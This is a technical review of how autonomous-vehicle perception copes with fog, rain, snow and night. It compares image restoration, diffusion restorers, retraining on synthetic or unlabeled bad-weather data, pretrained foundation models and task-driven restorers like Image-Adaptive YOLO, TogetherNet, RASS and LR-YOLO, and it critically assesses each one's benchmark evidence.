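### Diffusion models

Training on average error makes restored images look soft, because a blurred patch may have come from several different originals and the output with the smallest expected error is their average. Diffusion models produce one plausible original instead. They learn to estimate the random noise added to clean images in small steps during training. To restore a photograph, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time, guided by the degraded photograph at each step. The result is usually sharp and natural, but another run with different starting noise gives a slightly different picture, so some of the detail is invented. A later section examines the consequences for safety.

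The many steps also take time. *PhysDNet* estimates 3.1 seconds per image for one diffusion dehazer and 17 for another. *REVIVE* (2026), a system for repairing images from vandalised vehicle cameras, tried the image generator Stable Diffusion. Its repairs looked plausible but took 8.6 seconds on average, and a detector recovered fewer objects from them than from repairs made by faster methods. The system therefore doesn't make the vehicle wait for Stable Diffusion.

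### Results on perception tasks

Supporters cite tests that keep the perception network the same and change only its input. The table's scores are out of 100 and use IoU for road markings, mIoU for street scenes and mAP for detection. The last row comes from *PhysDNet*.

| Test | Clear | Degraded | Restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Porav and colleagues, road markings, real water drops | 59.4 | 39.6 | 54.4 |
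| Porav and colleagues, street scenes, rendered drops | 69.2 | 40.5 | 65.1 |
| Shahzad and colleagues, detection, extreme synthetic fog | 80 | 4 | 70 |
| Cheng and colleagues, detection, synthetic fog | not reported | 26.4 | 29.3 |
| *PhysDNet*, detection, synthetic fog | 14.3 | 8.6 | 11.8 |

Only the road-marking test used real degradation. Porav and colleagues mounted two cameras 29 mm apart behind a clear plastic chamber, sprayed water on the half in front of one lens and kept the other half dry. They drove around Oxford and collected about 50,000 pairs of wet and dry images of the same moving traffic. They trained a restoration network on a selection of these pairs and labeled the road markings in 500 test images.

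The drops cut the segmentation network's recall, the share of true marking pixels it found, from 92% to 63%, and restoration brought it back to 84%. Restoration also recovered about three quarters of the loss in IoU, beating the 43.4 IoU reached by retraining the segmentation network on rainy images. The drops came from the same sprayer in training and testing, so the experiment does not show how the network would cope with dirty water or a different lens cover. The restorer processed about one image per second at 1,280 by 960 pixels on an Nvidia Titan X, a desktop graphics card.

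Shahzad and colleagues report the largest improvement. They trained the detector YOLOv8n on clear KITTI images, and it detected almost nothing in their heaviest fog. They also trained a U-shaped network to turn foggy, rainy and snowy versions of KITTI images back into the originals. When this network processed the images first, the detector regained most of its clear-weather accuracy, reaching an mAP of 70. Restoration can't recover detail that is gone, so this result suggests that the fog had left most of the objects in the picture and had mainly made them unfamiliar to the detector.

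But the training and test images came from the same street dataset, and the same image-editing library added the fog to both, so the network was tested on the effect it had learned to reverse. The experiment therefore gives little idea of how the network would perform in real fog, which thickens with distance and varies from place to place. Shahzad and colleagues also left the added delay for later work.

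Cheng and colleagues report a smaller gain, but it is in one respect more convincing because they trained their dehazing network on a different collection of outdoor photographs, not on Foggy Cityscapes. The network still raised the mAP of an unchanged Faster R-CNN on Foggy Cityscapes by 2.94 points. Both sets of images used the standard fog formula, which must have helped. Without a score on clear images, we can't tell how much of the accuracy lost to fog the network recovered.

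*PhysDNet* compared several restorers using the same detector, a YOLOv8 trained on ordinary photographs. The images were near-infrared, which explains the low scores even in clear air, and the fog had a visibility of 50 m. Without restoration, the mAP was 8.6. AOD-Net, a tiny network, lowered it to 7.0 and DehazeFormer lowered it to 7.9, while FFA-Net raised it to 10.7 and DEA-Net to 11.1. On lighter fog, FFA-Net's PSNR had been only half a decibel higher than DehazeFormer's, so the difference in detection was hard to predict from PSNR. The fog in the detection test was thicker than any in training, which may have hurt some networks more than others.

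*PhysDNet*'s own network, which also uses scattered lidar distances, had the best result, 11.8. During training, a second output inverts the haze formula. The inversion is most sensitive where t is small, so the learning concentrates on the thickest fog. Adding this output to a medium-sized version of the network raised the gain in detection from 2.1 points to 3.1. Even the best network recovered only 55% of the loss caused by the fog.

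Restoration gives weaker results in real weather. Hasegawa and Katano, who favour restoration, note that in earlier studies on real rain and haze it seldom improved detection when the detector was left unchanged. Similarly, in drone tests by Feng and colleagues, dehazing changed the detection score on real haze only slightly and sometimes lowered it.

### UDA-Restoration and its missing scores

*UDA-Restoration* (Bibi and Kamal, 2026) addresses the shortage of real pairs of degraded and clean images with a method called Noise-DA. A restoration network learns from synthetic pairs while also processing real degraded images that have no clean originals. A diffusion model uses both sets of outputs to help estimate the noise added to a clean image. Training adjusts the restoration network to make these estimates more accurate, which makes its restored versions of real images look more like clean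 ones. The diffusion model is used only in training, so it adds no processing time on the vehicle. The training images came from six driving and traffic datasets, with degradations that included rain, fog, snow, blur, glare and noise.

Bibi and Kamal conclude that restored images led to better segmentation than degraded ones, and that Noise-DA gave the best segmentation of the methods they tested. Their segmentation table contains these scores:

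| Network and images | mIoU |
|---|---|
| U-Net, clean | 64.9 |
| U-Net, blurred | 49.7 |
| U-Net, foggy | 52.6 |
| Attention U-Net, condition not stated | 63.0 |
| DeepLabV3+, condition not stated | 41.0 |
| SegFormer-B4, condition not stated | 62.2 |

The first three rows show that blur lowered the U-Net's score by 15 points and fog lowered it by 12. The table doesn't show whether restoration helps, because it has no rows for the same U-Net on restored versions of the blurred and foggy images. The last three rows don't provide that comparison either, because each is for a different network. Bibi and Kamal describe SegFormer's score of 62.2 as the best and as a sign of robustness in difficult conditions, but the U-Net on clean images and the Attention U-Net both score higher. SegFormer's peak score on validation images during training was also 62.2, so the figure in the table probably has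 nothing to do with restoration.

The rest of the paper doesn't supply the missing numbers. The method section describes comparing segmentation before and after restoration, but the results contain only example pictures. In one set, the segmentation of a restored image looks more complete than that of the degraded one. In another, the outlines after Noise-DA look cleaner than those after a supervised NAFNet. A few chosen pictures can't establish an average gain, and they leave out the images on which restoration did nothing or did harm. The claim may still be true, since the tests with water drops and synthetic fog also suggest it.

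Bibi and Kamal report identical restoration scores for Noise-DA and a NAFNet trained on paired images, with a PSNR of 31.63 dB and an SSIM of 0.9777. They present this as evidence that their method matches supervised training. But two networks trained in different ways are unlikely to agree to the last digit on both measures, so one of the rows may be a copying error.

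## The case for training perception models on bad weather

Engineers can also retrain the network instead of restoring the image. A network trained on clear images fails in fog largely because its training data contained no fog, so supporters of this approach add foggy images. Their best evidence is ACDC, where training on labeled bad-weather images recovered about 40 of the 45 points that HRNet had lost. The retrained network also takes the camera image directly, so the vehicle runs no extra program and loses no time. In *DA-RAW*, Jeon, Seo and Min (2023) object that a restoration network in front of a detector takes a lot of computing and is trained separately from it. In *Bridging Clear and Adverse Driving Conditions*, Shapiro, Showgan and Mullick (2025) add that restoration networks often fail when several kinds of weather occur together.

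Training images of bad weather are scarce. *Time To Shine* (Rothmeier, 2024) reports that fog appears in 0.2% of the images in BDD100K, a large American driving dataset, and rain in 8%. Cityscapes and KITTI contain only clear weather. Researchers work around the shortage by adding weather to clear images, learning from unlabeled bad-weather images, or starting from a network already trained on a huge collection of photographs.

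### Adding weather to labeled images

Adding synthetic fog to a clear image doesn't change where the objects in it are, so the original labels still hold. A program can add the fog with the haze formula and motion blur with a similar model.

Assion, Gressner and colleagues (2024) built *A-BDD* from 1,820 labeled daytime photographs in BDD100K. They made 35 versions of each photograph, using seven effects, some of them combinations, at five strengths each, for a total of 63,700 images. A depth network estimated the distance at every pixel, which determined how opaque and blurred the fog should be there. A particle simulator produced rain streaks, and other programs greyed the sky, added puddles and reflections to the road, and simulated drops on the lens.

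To test the images, the team started with DeepLabv3, a segmentation network trained on BDD100K, which had an mIoU of 61.4 on BDD100K and 50.7 on real rain in ACDC. They fine-tuned a separate copy on each of the 35 sets, and 23 copies did better in real rain than the original. The best copy, fine-tuned on fairly light rain streaks, reached 52.1, a gain of 1.4 points. Training on the heaviest mixture of rain effects lowered the score to 48.4, and training on the densest fog lowered it to 49.3.

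Even the gain of 1.4 points is probably too high, because the team kept the best of 30 rounds of training for each copy and chose it using the same ACDC images as for the final score. Training sets with added sunglare also raised the score in rain by up to 0.6 points, although sunglare is unlikely to teach a network about rain.

The study's method of choosing synthetic images may be more useful than the gain itself. Assion and colleagues compared sets of images using FID, which measures how differently an image-recognition network responds to two sets. The closer a synthetic set was to real ACDC rain, the better the copy trained on it tended to perform (correlation −0.77). FID requires no labels, so a developer with some photographs of rain could discard poor synthetic sets before training.

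Researchers can also add bad weather to photographs with an image-editing model instead of a formula. *Object detection in adverse weather conditions for autonomous vehicles using Instruct Pix2Pix* (Gurbindo, Brando and colleagues, 2025) used a diffusion model that changes a photograph according to a written instruction. The instructions were for heavy rain and then for drops on the lens, with similar ones for fog, night and snow. Such a model can erase a pedestrian whose label remains, which would train a detector to report people who aren't there, so the team checked the edited images by hand. Of the 4,247 images for each condition, they discarded 30% of the foggy ones and 3% of the night ones.

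The experiment compared detectors trained on 7,083 clear images from BDD100K with detectors trained on a set of about the same size in which half the images were edited. The table gives their mAP on 250 real images for each condition, with the bad-weather images taken from ACDC and the clear ones from BDD100K.

| Test images | Faster R-CNN, clear only | Faster R-CNN, half edited | YOLOv10, clear only | YOLOv10, half edited |
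|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 63.5 | 72.8 | 37.5 | 37.2 |
| Fog | 42.9 | 44.9 | 25.5 | 25.6 |
| Night | 34.5 | 41.3 | 18.2 | 16.9 |
| Rain | 34.8 | 37.5 | 19.2 | 18.2 |
| Snow | 41.3 | 43.5 | 22.4 | 21.5 |

Faster R-CNN gained 2 to 7 points in bad weather, and YOLOv10 gained nothing. Faster R-CNN's largest gain, 9 points, was on clear images, so the edited images may have helped mainly by adding variety to a small training set rather than by teaching the detector about weather. In a driving simulator, where training and test images were much more alike, the same method raised Faster R-CNN's mAP in fog from 63.5 to 78.1.

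Training on synthetic weather can also make a detector worse in real weather. Jeon and colleagues trained Faster R-CNN on Cityscapes images with rain added by Tremblay and colleagues' physics-based renderer. Its mAP rose from 31.4 to 41.8 on rendered rain but fell from 31.6 to 22.1 on real rain in BDD100K. The detector seems to have adapted to features of the rendered rain that real rain lacks.

### Learning from unlabeled bad-weather images

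Real photographs avoid this problem, and a fleet of cars can collect them cheaply as long as nobody has to label them. In teacher-student training, a network supplies the missing labels. The teacher and the student are two copies of the same segmentation network. At each training step, the student first learns from a clear image with correct labels. The teacher then labels a bad-weather image, and the student learns from those labels too, but they count for less when the teacher is unsure. Finally, the teacher's parameters move slightly towards the student's:

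teacher = 0.999 · teacher + 0.001 · student

A common choice for the factor is 0.999, which makes the teacher roughly an average of the student over the last thousand steps, so one misleading image barely changes the labels. Many methods also cut objects out of the clear image and paste them into the bad-weather one, which gives the student some correct labels in every picture.

The teacher and student networks can reinforce each other's mistakes. If the teacher labels a night sky as a building, the student learns the mistake and passes it back. *CoDA* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2024) reduces this risk by starting with easier conditions. For the first 1,200 steps, the network trains on daytime fog, rain and snow, together with 1,200 generated images of slight bad weather. It then trains on night images for 4,000 steps. This cycle repeats until step 12,000, after which the program draws images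 from all conditions at random. During training, small extra modules handle dark and less dark images separately. Removing them afterwards changed the score by only 0.1 points, so the vehicle can run the network without them and needs no extra computing.

Trained on labeled Cityscapes images and unlabeled ACDC images, this method reached an mIoU of 72.6 on the ACDC test set, compared with 70.4 for MIC, the method it builds on. The gain was largest at night, where the score rose from 57.2 to 66.4.

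The total gain from adaptation is much larger than the gain from the order of training. *Heuristic Self-Paced Learning for Domain Adaptive Semantic Segmentation under Adverse Conditions* lists a score of 38.0 for DeepLabv2 trained only on clear images and 58.7 for the same network after adaptation. The paper criticises fixed easy-to-hard training orders. In its method, a second network learns by trial and error which classes the student network should train on next, and the training program pastes those classes into the mixed images. With a stronger segmentation network, this method scores within half a point of both Gong and colleagues' method and *Ultra*, which trains restoration and segmentation together.

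These differences of a few tenths of a point are too small to rank the methods. When Gong and colleagues trained MIC three times with different random starting values, its scores on the ACDC validation images varied by 4.7 points. Their own training order, followed by random mixing, reduced the spread to 0.7 points, which may be more valuable than the higher average. As with training on the ACDC labels, part of each score comes from learning the local streets and the camera.

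In object detection, the gains from unlabeled images are smaller. Jeon and colleagues separate the difference in scenery between two datasets from the damage done by rain or snow. To reduce the scenery difference, they train a classifier to tell clear images from bad-weather ones by the detector's internal features, and train the detector to produce features the classifier can't tell apart. To reduce the weather damage, they make the features of objects of the same class more alike, whether or not rain obscures them. Without synthetic weather, mAP on BDD100K rose from 31.6 to 34.5 in rain and from 27.9 to 30.3 in snow. Two older methods that didn't separate scenery from weather lowered mAP in rain.

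### Starting from a large pretrained model

Cityscapes has about 3,000 finely labeled training images. A network trained on little else learns the look of those streets, including their good weather. Vision foundation models are first trained on far more images. DINOv2, for example, learned general image features from 142 million unlabeled photographs. That collection must include plenty of rain and fog, so bad weather is unlikely to be entirely new to such a model. It only has to learn which features correspond to road, pole or rider.

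Retraining all of a pretrained model's parameters on a few thousand images can erase its general knowledge. *Rein++* (Wei, Ma and colleagues, 2025) therefore keeps the pretrained parameters fixed and inserts a small set of adjustable values, called tokens, between the layers. At each layer, the program compares the tokens with the features at every point of the image and uses the result to calculate a correction that it adds to the features. Training changes these tokens and the part of the network that outputs the labels, but leaves more than 99% of the pretrained model unchanged.

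To test how well such models transfer, Wei and colleagues trained them on street scenes from a video game and tested them on three sets of real photographs. With DINOv2 fixed and only the output part trained, the average mIoU was 65.5. The best of six earlier methods, which used smaller networks, averaged 55.9. The experiment did not address weather, but large pretrained models seem to transfer well to bad weather too. Shapiro and colleagues quote an ACDC score of 77.6 for Rein, the earlier version of this method, and 77.9 for VLTSeg, which also builds on a large pretrained model. Neither was trained on any ACDC images, yet both scored higher than the HRNet trained on the ACDC labels.

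Shapiro and colleagues at Bosch measured how much bad-weather training still adds to such a model. They recorded drives in a simulator and replayed each one in fog, rain and darkness, which gave them matched pairs of images that are almost impossible to photograph. A diffusion model made some of the pictures more realistic, and the team restored the simulator's version of things the model tended to get wrong, such as cyclists. Another network learned from these pairs to turn real clear photographs into bad-weather ones. The team then trained Rein on different sets of images, all including labeled clear photographs from ACDC. The table gives the average mIoU over ten runs on the ACDC validation images.

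| Added to the clear images | Fog | Rain | Night | Snow | Clear | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 83.5 | 78.7 | 57.8 | 77.0 | 78.6 | 75.1 |
| Simple image edits | 83.3 | 79.5 | 60.6 | 77.8 | 78.2 | 75.9 |
| Simple edits and generated images | 83.4 | 79.0 | 60.5 | 77.9 | 81.7 | 76.5 |
| Real bad-weather images with labels | 85.5 | 82.4 | 62.1 | 82.5 | 78.8 | 78.3 |

The generated images raised the overall score by 1.4 points, but nearly all of their advantage over simple edits such as darkening and blurring came in clear weather. In fog and rain, generated and edited images each added less than one point, while real labeled images added 2 to 4. The clear-weather ACDC photographs also show the same places as the bad-weather ones, so every version of the network had already been trained on images of those streets.

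A large pretrained model adds no processing step at run time, but it makes perception itself take more computation. The versions cited here have about 300 million parameters, and a small drone's computer may be unable to run them fast enough.

### Training depth networks

Depth networks that learn from video need a different approach, because adding rainy and night-time video to their training made them worse. Gasperini and colleagues measured this effect in a 2023 paper and proposed a solution called md4all. They first train a teacher network on clear daytime video, where a point keeps its brightness from one frame to the next. An image-translation network then makes rainy and night-time versions of the clear frames. A student network receives either a clear frame or a translated version of it, and must reproduce the depth map that the teacher computed from the clear frame. Translation changes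 how the scene looks but should leave every object in place, so the same depth map is right for all versions.

On nuScenes, this lowered AbsRel from 0.173 to 0.141 in rain and from 0.283 to 0.192 at night, while the error on clear days stayed at 0.137. For networks that learn from lidar, the same idea avoids the false distances that rain produces, because a rainy version of a clear-day image can keep the original lidar measurements. However, the student copies its teacher's mistakes and can't be expected to do better than the teacher.

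Later work has extended the idea to other kinds of depth network. *RoSe* (2025) added bad weather to pairs of clear images and trained a stereo network to find the same disparities in both versions. Sun and colleagues trained Depth Anything V2 to produce the same output for an image before and after they degraded it, which led to the small gain on blurred images described earlier. Yan, Zhang and Tan adjusted only a few parameters of a pretrained model, as Wei and colleagues did for segmentation, and needed only a few clear images. *OpenDepth* (2026) also built on a pretrained network, and its lower errors at night support that approach.

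### Objections to retraining

The oldest objection to training on bad weather is that labels like those Sakaridis and colleagues made for ACDC cost too much. Synthetic weather, teacher-student training and pretrained models avoid most of this cost, but they don't fully replace real labels. In the Bosch experiments, real labeled images beat the best synthetic set by 1.8 points in segmentation and 3.4 points in object detection.

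Retraining also prepares a network only for the conditions in its training images. The rain in ACDC and BDD100K is mostly light compared with a cloudburst, and the heaviest synthetic rain in *A-BDD* lowered the score. Even methods meant for all weather may need tuning for each kind. Gong and colleagues class an image as severe by its share of dark pixels, with a limit of 38% for ACDC but 5% for two sets of foggy images. Supporters can reply that pretrained models were trained on a far wider range of conditions than any driving dataset contains, and the ACDC scores of Rein and VLTSeg support this.

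Training a network on fog may make it worse in clear weather, where vehicles do most of their driving. The evidence is mixed. In the simulator experiments of Gurbindo and colleagues, training with edited images lowered Faster R-CNN's mAP on clear images from 88.1 to 83.8. The small drone network in *FlyAwareV2* lost 6 points on clear rendered images when it was also trained on rain, fog and night. But in the Bosch study the score on clear images rose by 3 points, and md4all left the error on clear days unchanged. A small network may lack the capacity to learn the other conditions without losing some accuracy in clear weather, while a large one has enough for both.

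The hardest objection to answer, from Hasegawa and Katano, is that a carmaker must validate a retrained network again. Supporters of retraining can reply that restoration saves only the clear-weather part of that work. Gurbindo and colleagues point out that automotive safety standards require complete, representative and balanced data for every driving scenario a system must handle, for both training and validation. Synthetic images could fill some of the gaps, but the manufacturer would then have to show that they are a fair substitute for real weather. Assion and colleagues tried to show this with a classifier trained to recognise weather in real photographs. It classed over 91% of their images with heavier fog as fog, but of those with the lightest mixture of rain effects, it classed 46% as fog and only about 10% as rain.

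## The case for restoring images for the network instead of the eye

Ordinary restoration networks are trained to match a clean photograph or to produce a picture that people find natural. Neither goal is the same as improving detection, and some researchers think this is why restoring images first often helps less than expected in real weather. They would keep the restoration network but train it to improve the perception network's accuracy.

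*Visual Recognition-Driven Image Restoration for Multiple Degradation with Intrinsic Semantics Recovery* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2023) compared dehazing methods on bird photographs with synthetic haze, using a classifier trained on clear photographs. DehazeNet's output had a PSNR of 14.3 dB, and the classifier recognised 7% of the birds in it. AOD-Net's output matched the clean originals less closely, at 13.3 dB, but the classifier recognised 24% of the birds.

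*TogetherNet* (2022) tested dehazing on RTTS, the usual test set in this field, which has 4,322 real hazy photographs with labeled people, cars, buses, bicycles and motorcycles. A detector trained on clear images had an mAP of 50.4 on the raw photographs and between 47.5 and 50.8 after each of four dehazing methods. However, the dehazing networks were trained only on indoor images, which probably made them less effective outdoors.

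### Adding the task to the loss

A loss is the number that training reduces. For a restorer R placed in front of a detector D, the combined loss is

L = ‖R(x) − c‖ + β · ℓ(D(R(x)), y)

where x is the degraded image, c is its clean original and y is the set of correct boxes. The first term is the image error, the difference between the restored picture and the clean one. For the second term, the program runs the detector on the restored picture and measures how wrong its boxes and classes are. The weight β sets how much the detection error counts, and with β = 0 the formula describes ordinary restoration.

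The second term, the detection error, changes which pixels matter. The distant pedestrian in the earlier PSNR example covers 85 of 1.44 million pixels, so losing that person hardly changes the image error but counts as a whole missed object in the detection error.

To reduce the loss, the training program first calculates how the detection error would change if each pixel of the restored image became slightly brighter or darker, working back through every layer of the detector. It adds the corresponding change in the image error. Then it calculates how each of the restorer's parameters affects each pixel and adjusts the parameters slightly to lower the total loss. If a sharper outline around the pedestrian would make the detector more confident, the restorer learns to sharpen it, even if the result looks unnatural.

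### Freezing the detector or training it too

The program can leave the detector's parameters unchanged (frozen) or adjust them together with the restorer's. A frozen detector keeps its accuracy on clear images, but the restorer may learn to add faint patterns that raise that detector's confidence and are useless to any other network. Training both lets them adapt to each other, but it leaves the manufacturer with a new detector that may do worse in clear weather.

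*Rethinking Image Restoration for Object Detection* (Sun, Ren and colleagues, 2022) freezes the detector to protect its clear-weather accuracy. It also explains that β is hard to set because reducing the image error and reducing the detector's error can require different changes to the restored image. Sometimes no weighting of the two produces an image that the detector reads correctly. The method therefore replaces the sum with two steps. First, a program starts from the clean original and shifts its pixels, within a narrow limit, in whichever direction reduces the detector's error. This reverses an adversarial attack, which normally uses tiny pixel changes to make a network fail. Second, the restorer trains on image error alone, with the altered picture as its target.

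To find out how much such small changes could achieve, the team applied the first step directly to the RTTS photographs, which raised the mAP of a frozen YOLOv3 from 42.8 to over 70. The program used the correct boxes to choose the changes, which a vehicle could not do, so this result is an upper limit. It shows how strongly a detector can react to changes that a person would barely notice.

Training on the task also worked best outside driving, in *Restore What Matters* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which tested face recognition in long-range video blurred by turbulent air. Restoring every video changed the average of three recognition scores by −0.07%. Adding a small classifier that skips restoration for about 70% of the videos that are already clean brought the change to +0.57%, and training the restorer on recognition errors as well brought it to +1.0%. A vehicle could use the same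 kind of switch to skip restoration in clear weather, though the gains here are small.

### Filters that adapt to each image

*Image-Adaptive YOLO for Object Detection in Adverse Weather Conditions* (Liu, Ren and colleagues, 2021) describes a system that uses six simple filters instead of a large restoration network. The filters adjust fog, white balance, brightness, contrast, tone and sharpness. A network with only 165,000 parameters takes a copy of each photograph, shrunk to 256 by 256 pixels, and outputs 15 numbers that set the filters. The filters then process the full-size photograph before YOLOv3 detects objects in it.

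The fog filter is the dark channel method with an adjustable strength ω:

t = 1 − ω · (darkest recorded value)/A

In the earlier fog example, full strength (ω = 1) gives the correct transmission of about 0.22. With ω = 0.5, the estimate is 0.61, so the filter removes much less haze.

Each filter is a formula, so the training program can calculate how the filter's settings affect the detection error. The loss is this error alone, without an image error, so the method needs labeled boxes but no clean originals. The detector trains along with the small network, and about two thirds of the training images receive synthetic fog. The table gives mAP.

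| Method | Clear | Synthetic fog | Real haze (RTTS) |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 trained on clear images | 70.1 | 31.1 | 28.8 |
| YOLOv3 trained on clear and foggy images | 64.1 | 63.4 | 30.8 |
| GridDehaze, then the clean-trained YOLOv3 | not reported | 58.2 | 31.4 |
| Image-Adaptive YOLO | 73.2 | 72.0 | 37.1 |

Adding fog to the training images lowered the plain YOLOv3's score in clear weather by 6 points but raised the adaptive version's by 3. The filters added 13 ms per image on a Tesla V100, a data-centre graphics card. Leaving out either the fog filter or the sharpening filter lowered the score on real haze by about 2 points, so fog removal was not especially important among the filters. *ERUP-YOLO* (2024) develops the idea with simpler filters and reports higher accuracy than earlier adaptive versions of YOLOv3.

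### Restoration used only in training

A detector can also benefit from restoration without receiving a restored image. In *TogetherNet*, the detector YOLOX and a restoration network share a backbone. Training optimizes the backbone's features for both detecting objects and reconstructing the clean image. Engineers then remove the restoration branch, so it adds no computing time in the vehicle.

The loss is 0.2 times the detection error plus 0.8 times the image error. On RTTS, YOLOX trained on synthetic fog scored 51.2. Adding the restoration branch raised the score to 56.1, and three further changes to the detector raised it to 61.6. Removing only the restoration branch from this final version lowered the score to 55.0, so restoration added about 5 to 7 points.

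These scores depend on the weights, as Sun and colleagues warned. Equal weights gave 53.8, and weights of 0.1 and 1.2 gave 58.1. The team chose the weights based on their RTTS scores, so 61.6 probably overestimates performance on haze they haven't tested. The detector also failed in heavy fog, in which people also had trouble finding the objects.

The team also passed the restored pictures to the detector, and accuracy dropped sharply. They attribute the drop to restoration weakening some features of the original photograph and creating a new domain shift.

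### Guidance from segmentation, depth and internal features

Shyam and Yoo, in *PAIR*, argue that a detection error is too coarse a guide for driving. It rewards the restorer for improving the regions inside the boxes and ignores the rest of the picture. Their loss therefore uses segmentation and depth, which cover every pixel:

L = 1 · pixel error + 0.1 · contrastive error + 10 · SSIM error + 1 · segmentation error + 1 · depth error

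The contrastive error falls as the output becomes more like the clean image and less like the degraded one. Large pretrained networks generate the segmentation and depth labels, so these don't have to be made by hand. The restorer has two stages. The first adjusts simple filters, as Image-Adaptive YOLO does, but separately for each patch, since glare or blur may affect only part of a frame. The second is a small U-shaped network that restores what the filters could not.

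On ACDC, a segmentation network scored an mIoU of 47.6 on the unrestored images and 56.0 after this restorer. Six ordinary dehazing methods lowered the score to between 32 and 40, though ACDC also contains night, rain and snow, which dehazers are not built for. GIQE, an earlier general-purpose restorer that was not trained on perception errors, reached 53.4. For depth in real fog, the root mean square error was 15.4 without restoration, 11.0 with this restorer and 10.7 with GIQE. Much of the improvement may therefore come from handling several degradations at once, and less from training on perception errors.

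Yang and colleagues use no task labels. They freeze the first layers of a network already trained to recognise objects, and train a decoder to turn the features from these layers back into pictures. Then they freeze the decoder too, and train a module between the two to correct the features of a degraded image until they resemble those of the clean one. On the hazy birds, this method reached a classification accuracy of 72.1%, against 69.6% for the restorer MPRNet, although MPRNet had a higher PSNR (18.8 against 17.6 dB). With the same parameters, the method then restored hazy pictures of crowds for a separate person detector, which scored 79.3, compared with 78.6 after MPRNet.

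### Diffusion-based restoration for segmentation

A diffusion model can restore an object convincingly but incorrectly. *Restoration Adaptation for Semantic Segmentation on Low Quality Images* (Guan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a restorer turned a blurred bag on a bicycle into a sharp box, and the segmentation network labeled it a box. The paper's method, RASS, uses two training stages to try to prevent such errors.

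The first stage adapts Stable Diffusion to restore an image in a single step, guided by a list of the objects in the scene. Each word in the list has an attention map that shows which parts of the picture it influences. An extra loss term penalises attention outside the object's true outline, so the word "bag" should affect only the bag. The second stage keeps the adapted parameters but replaces the part of the model that draws the final picture with a segmentation head. This head reads the model's cleaned-up internal features, so RASS segments the scene without producing a restored image.

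The team tested RASS on computer-degraded images from ADE20K, a set of everyday scenes, and on 100 real low-quality photographs. The table gives the mIoU of three versions of each network: one trained on good images, the same network with the restorer from the first stage of RASS in front of it, and one fine-tuned on degraded images.

| Network | Synthetic: unrestored | Restored first | Fine-tuned | Real: unrestored | Restored first | Fine-tuned |
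|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SegFormer | 26.4 | 44.3 | 34.6 | 22.5 | 25.3 | 22.6 |
| Mask2Former | 37.2 | 45.6 | 44.2 | 33.2 | 34.8 | 34.4 |
| PEM+ | 33.6 | 45.5 | 41.5 | 33.5 | 31.8 | 34.4 |
| RASS | – | 46.8 | 47.4 | – | 37.8 | 39.8 |

RASS did best when it received the degraded images directly. Without the first stage, the same large network scored 44.6 on the synthetic images, so learning to restore added almost 3 points. For the other networks in the table, restoring the images first beat fine-tuning on synthetic images by about 1 point for Mask2Former, 4 for PEM+ and 10 for SegFormer. However, the restorer had trained on degradations from the same program. On real photographs the advantage shrank to less than 3 points, and restoration made PEM+ perform worse.

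RASS processes 3.4 images per second on an Nvidia H20, a data-centre chip, which is too slow for a car. With 1.8 billion parameters, it is also far too large for a small drone. Guan and colleagues report that because Stable Diffusion works on a compressed version of the image, RASS has trouble with small objects, which on a road include distant pedestrians.

### Why a restorer and a detector can make an unstable chain

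Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Delving into Cascaded Instability*, offer a general explanation for why restoring first is unreliable. It rests on the Lipschitz constant, which limits how much a function's output can change when its input changes. A function f has Lipschitz constant C if, for any two inputs,

‖f(x₁) − f(x₂)‖ ≤ C · ‖x₁ − x₂‖

A small C means similar images always give similar outputs. When one function feeds another, their constants multiply. If a restorer has a constant of 2 and a detector has a constant of 20, a small change in the camera image can become up to 40 times as large in the detector's output.

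A restorer changes its output smoothly, because slightly thicker haze needs only a slightly stronger correction. A detector makes yes-or-no decisions, so a pedestrian disappears from its output if its confidence falls just below the threshold. Zhao and colleagues measured how strongly small changes in each test image affect the output. This sensitivity was between 1 and 3.5 for the restorer ConvIR and nearly ten times as large for the detector YOLOv8. When the restorer fed its output to the detector, a slight change in haze shifted nearly half of the detector's internal features. However, multiplying the two sensitivities gives only the worst case for the combined system, because the restorer's errors may not be the kind to which the detector is most sensitive.

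The mismatch also affects training. A small change in a detector's parameters can change its error abruptly, so a restorer trained together with the detector receives erratic corrections from it.

The proposed remedy, LR-YOLO, closely resembles *TogetherNet*. A restoration branch takes its input from the first three stages of the detector's backbone. The loss is the detection error, plus 10 times the restoration error, plus 0.01 times a penalty on how strongly the output reacts to changes in the parameters. The table shows results for YOLOv8 on the real hazy images of RTTS after training on synthetic haze.

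| Version | mAP |
|---|---|
| Trained on haze, no restoration | 49.3 |
| ConvIR restores the image first | 49.3 |
| Image-Adaptive YOLO's filters | 47.7 |
| Restoration branch only | 51.3 |
| Penalty only | 50.1 |
| Both (LR-YOLO) | 53.2 |

The 3.9-point gain over training on haze is solid evidence for the method but weaker evidence for the theory. Adversarial training, which directly teaches a detector to withstand small changes to its input, lowered the score to 40.8. Limiting the detector's sensitivity through its weights reached only 50.1. Both should have helped more if sensitivity were the whole problem. The restoration branch may work mainly because it forces the backbone to keep detail that detection training alone would discard.

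LR-YOLO, trained separately for each condition, also beat the chained systems by 2 to 3 points on synthetic motion blur, rain and snow. With two other detectors, RT-DETR and Faster R-CNN, its lead over ConvIR on real haze was under 2 points.

### Objections

A restorer trained on one network's errors may help only that network. A car that runs separate networks for lanes, objects and distances could need a restorer for each, which would remove much of the saving that made restoration attractive. Yang and colleagues' restorer served two tasks with the same parameters, and Shyam and Yoo's improved both segmentation and depth estimation. These are partial solutions, but each added task brings another loss weight to tune.

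The approach can also lose the modular advantage of ordinary restoration, which leaves the tested perception network unchanged. Image-Adaptive YOLO, *TogetherNet*, LR-YOLO and RASS all produce a new perception network, so a carmaker would have to repeat its validation. The last three also give an engineer no restored image to inspect. In practice they belong with the methods that train the network on bad weather, with restoration as an extra training task. Only methods that freeze the perception network, such as those of Sun and colleagues and Yang and colleagues, keep the modular advantage.

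The most serious weakness of these methods is that they train mostly on synthetic degradation, and their gains shrink on real images. Compared with the clean-trained YOLOv3, Image-Adaptive YOLO gained 41 points on synthetic fog and 8 on real haze. The synthetic fog in Image-Adaptive YOLO and TogetherNet is also crude. Both calculate a pixel's distance from its position in the frame, so the fog is always thickest in the middle of the picture. A nearby person in the centre gets denser fog than distant buildings at the edges.

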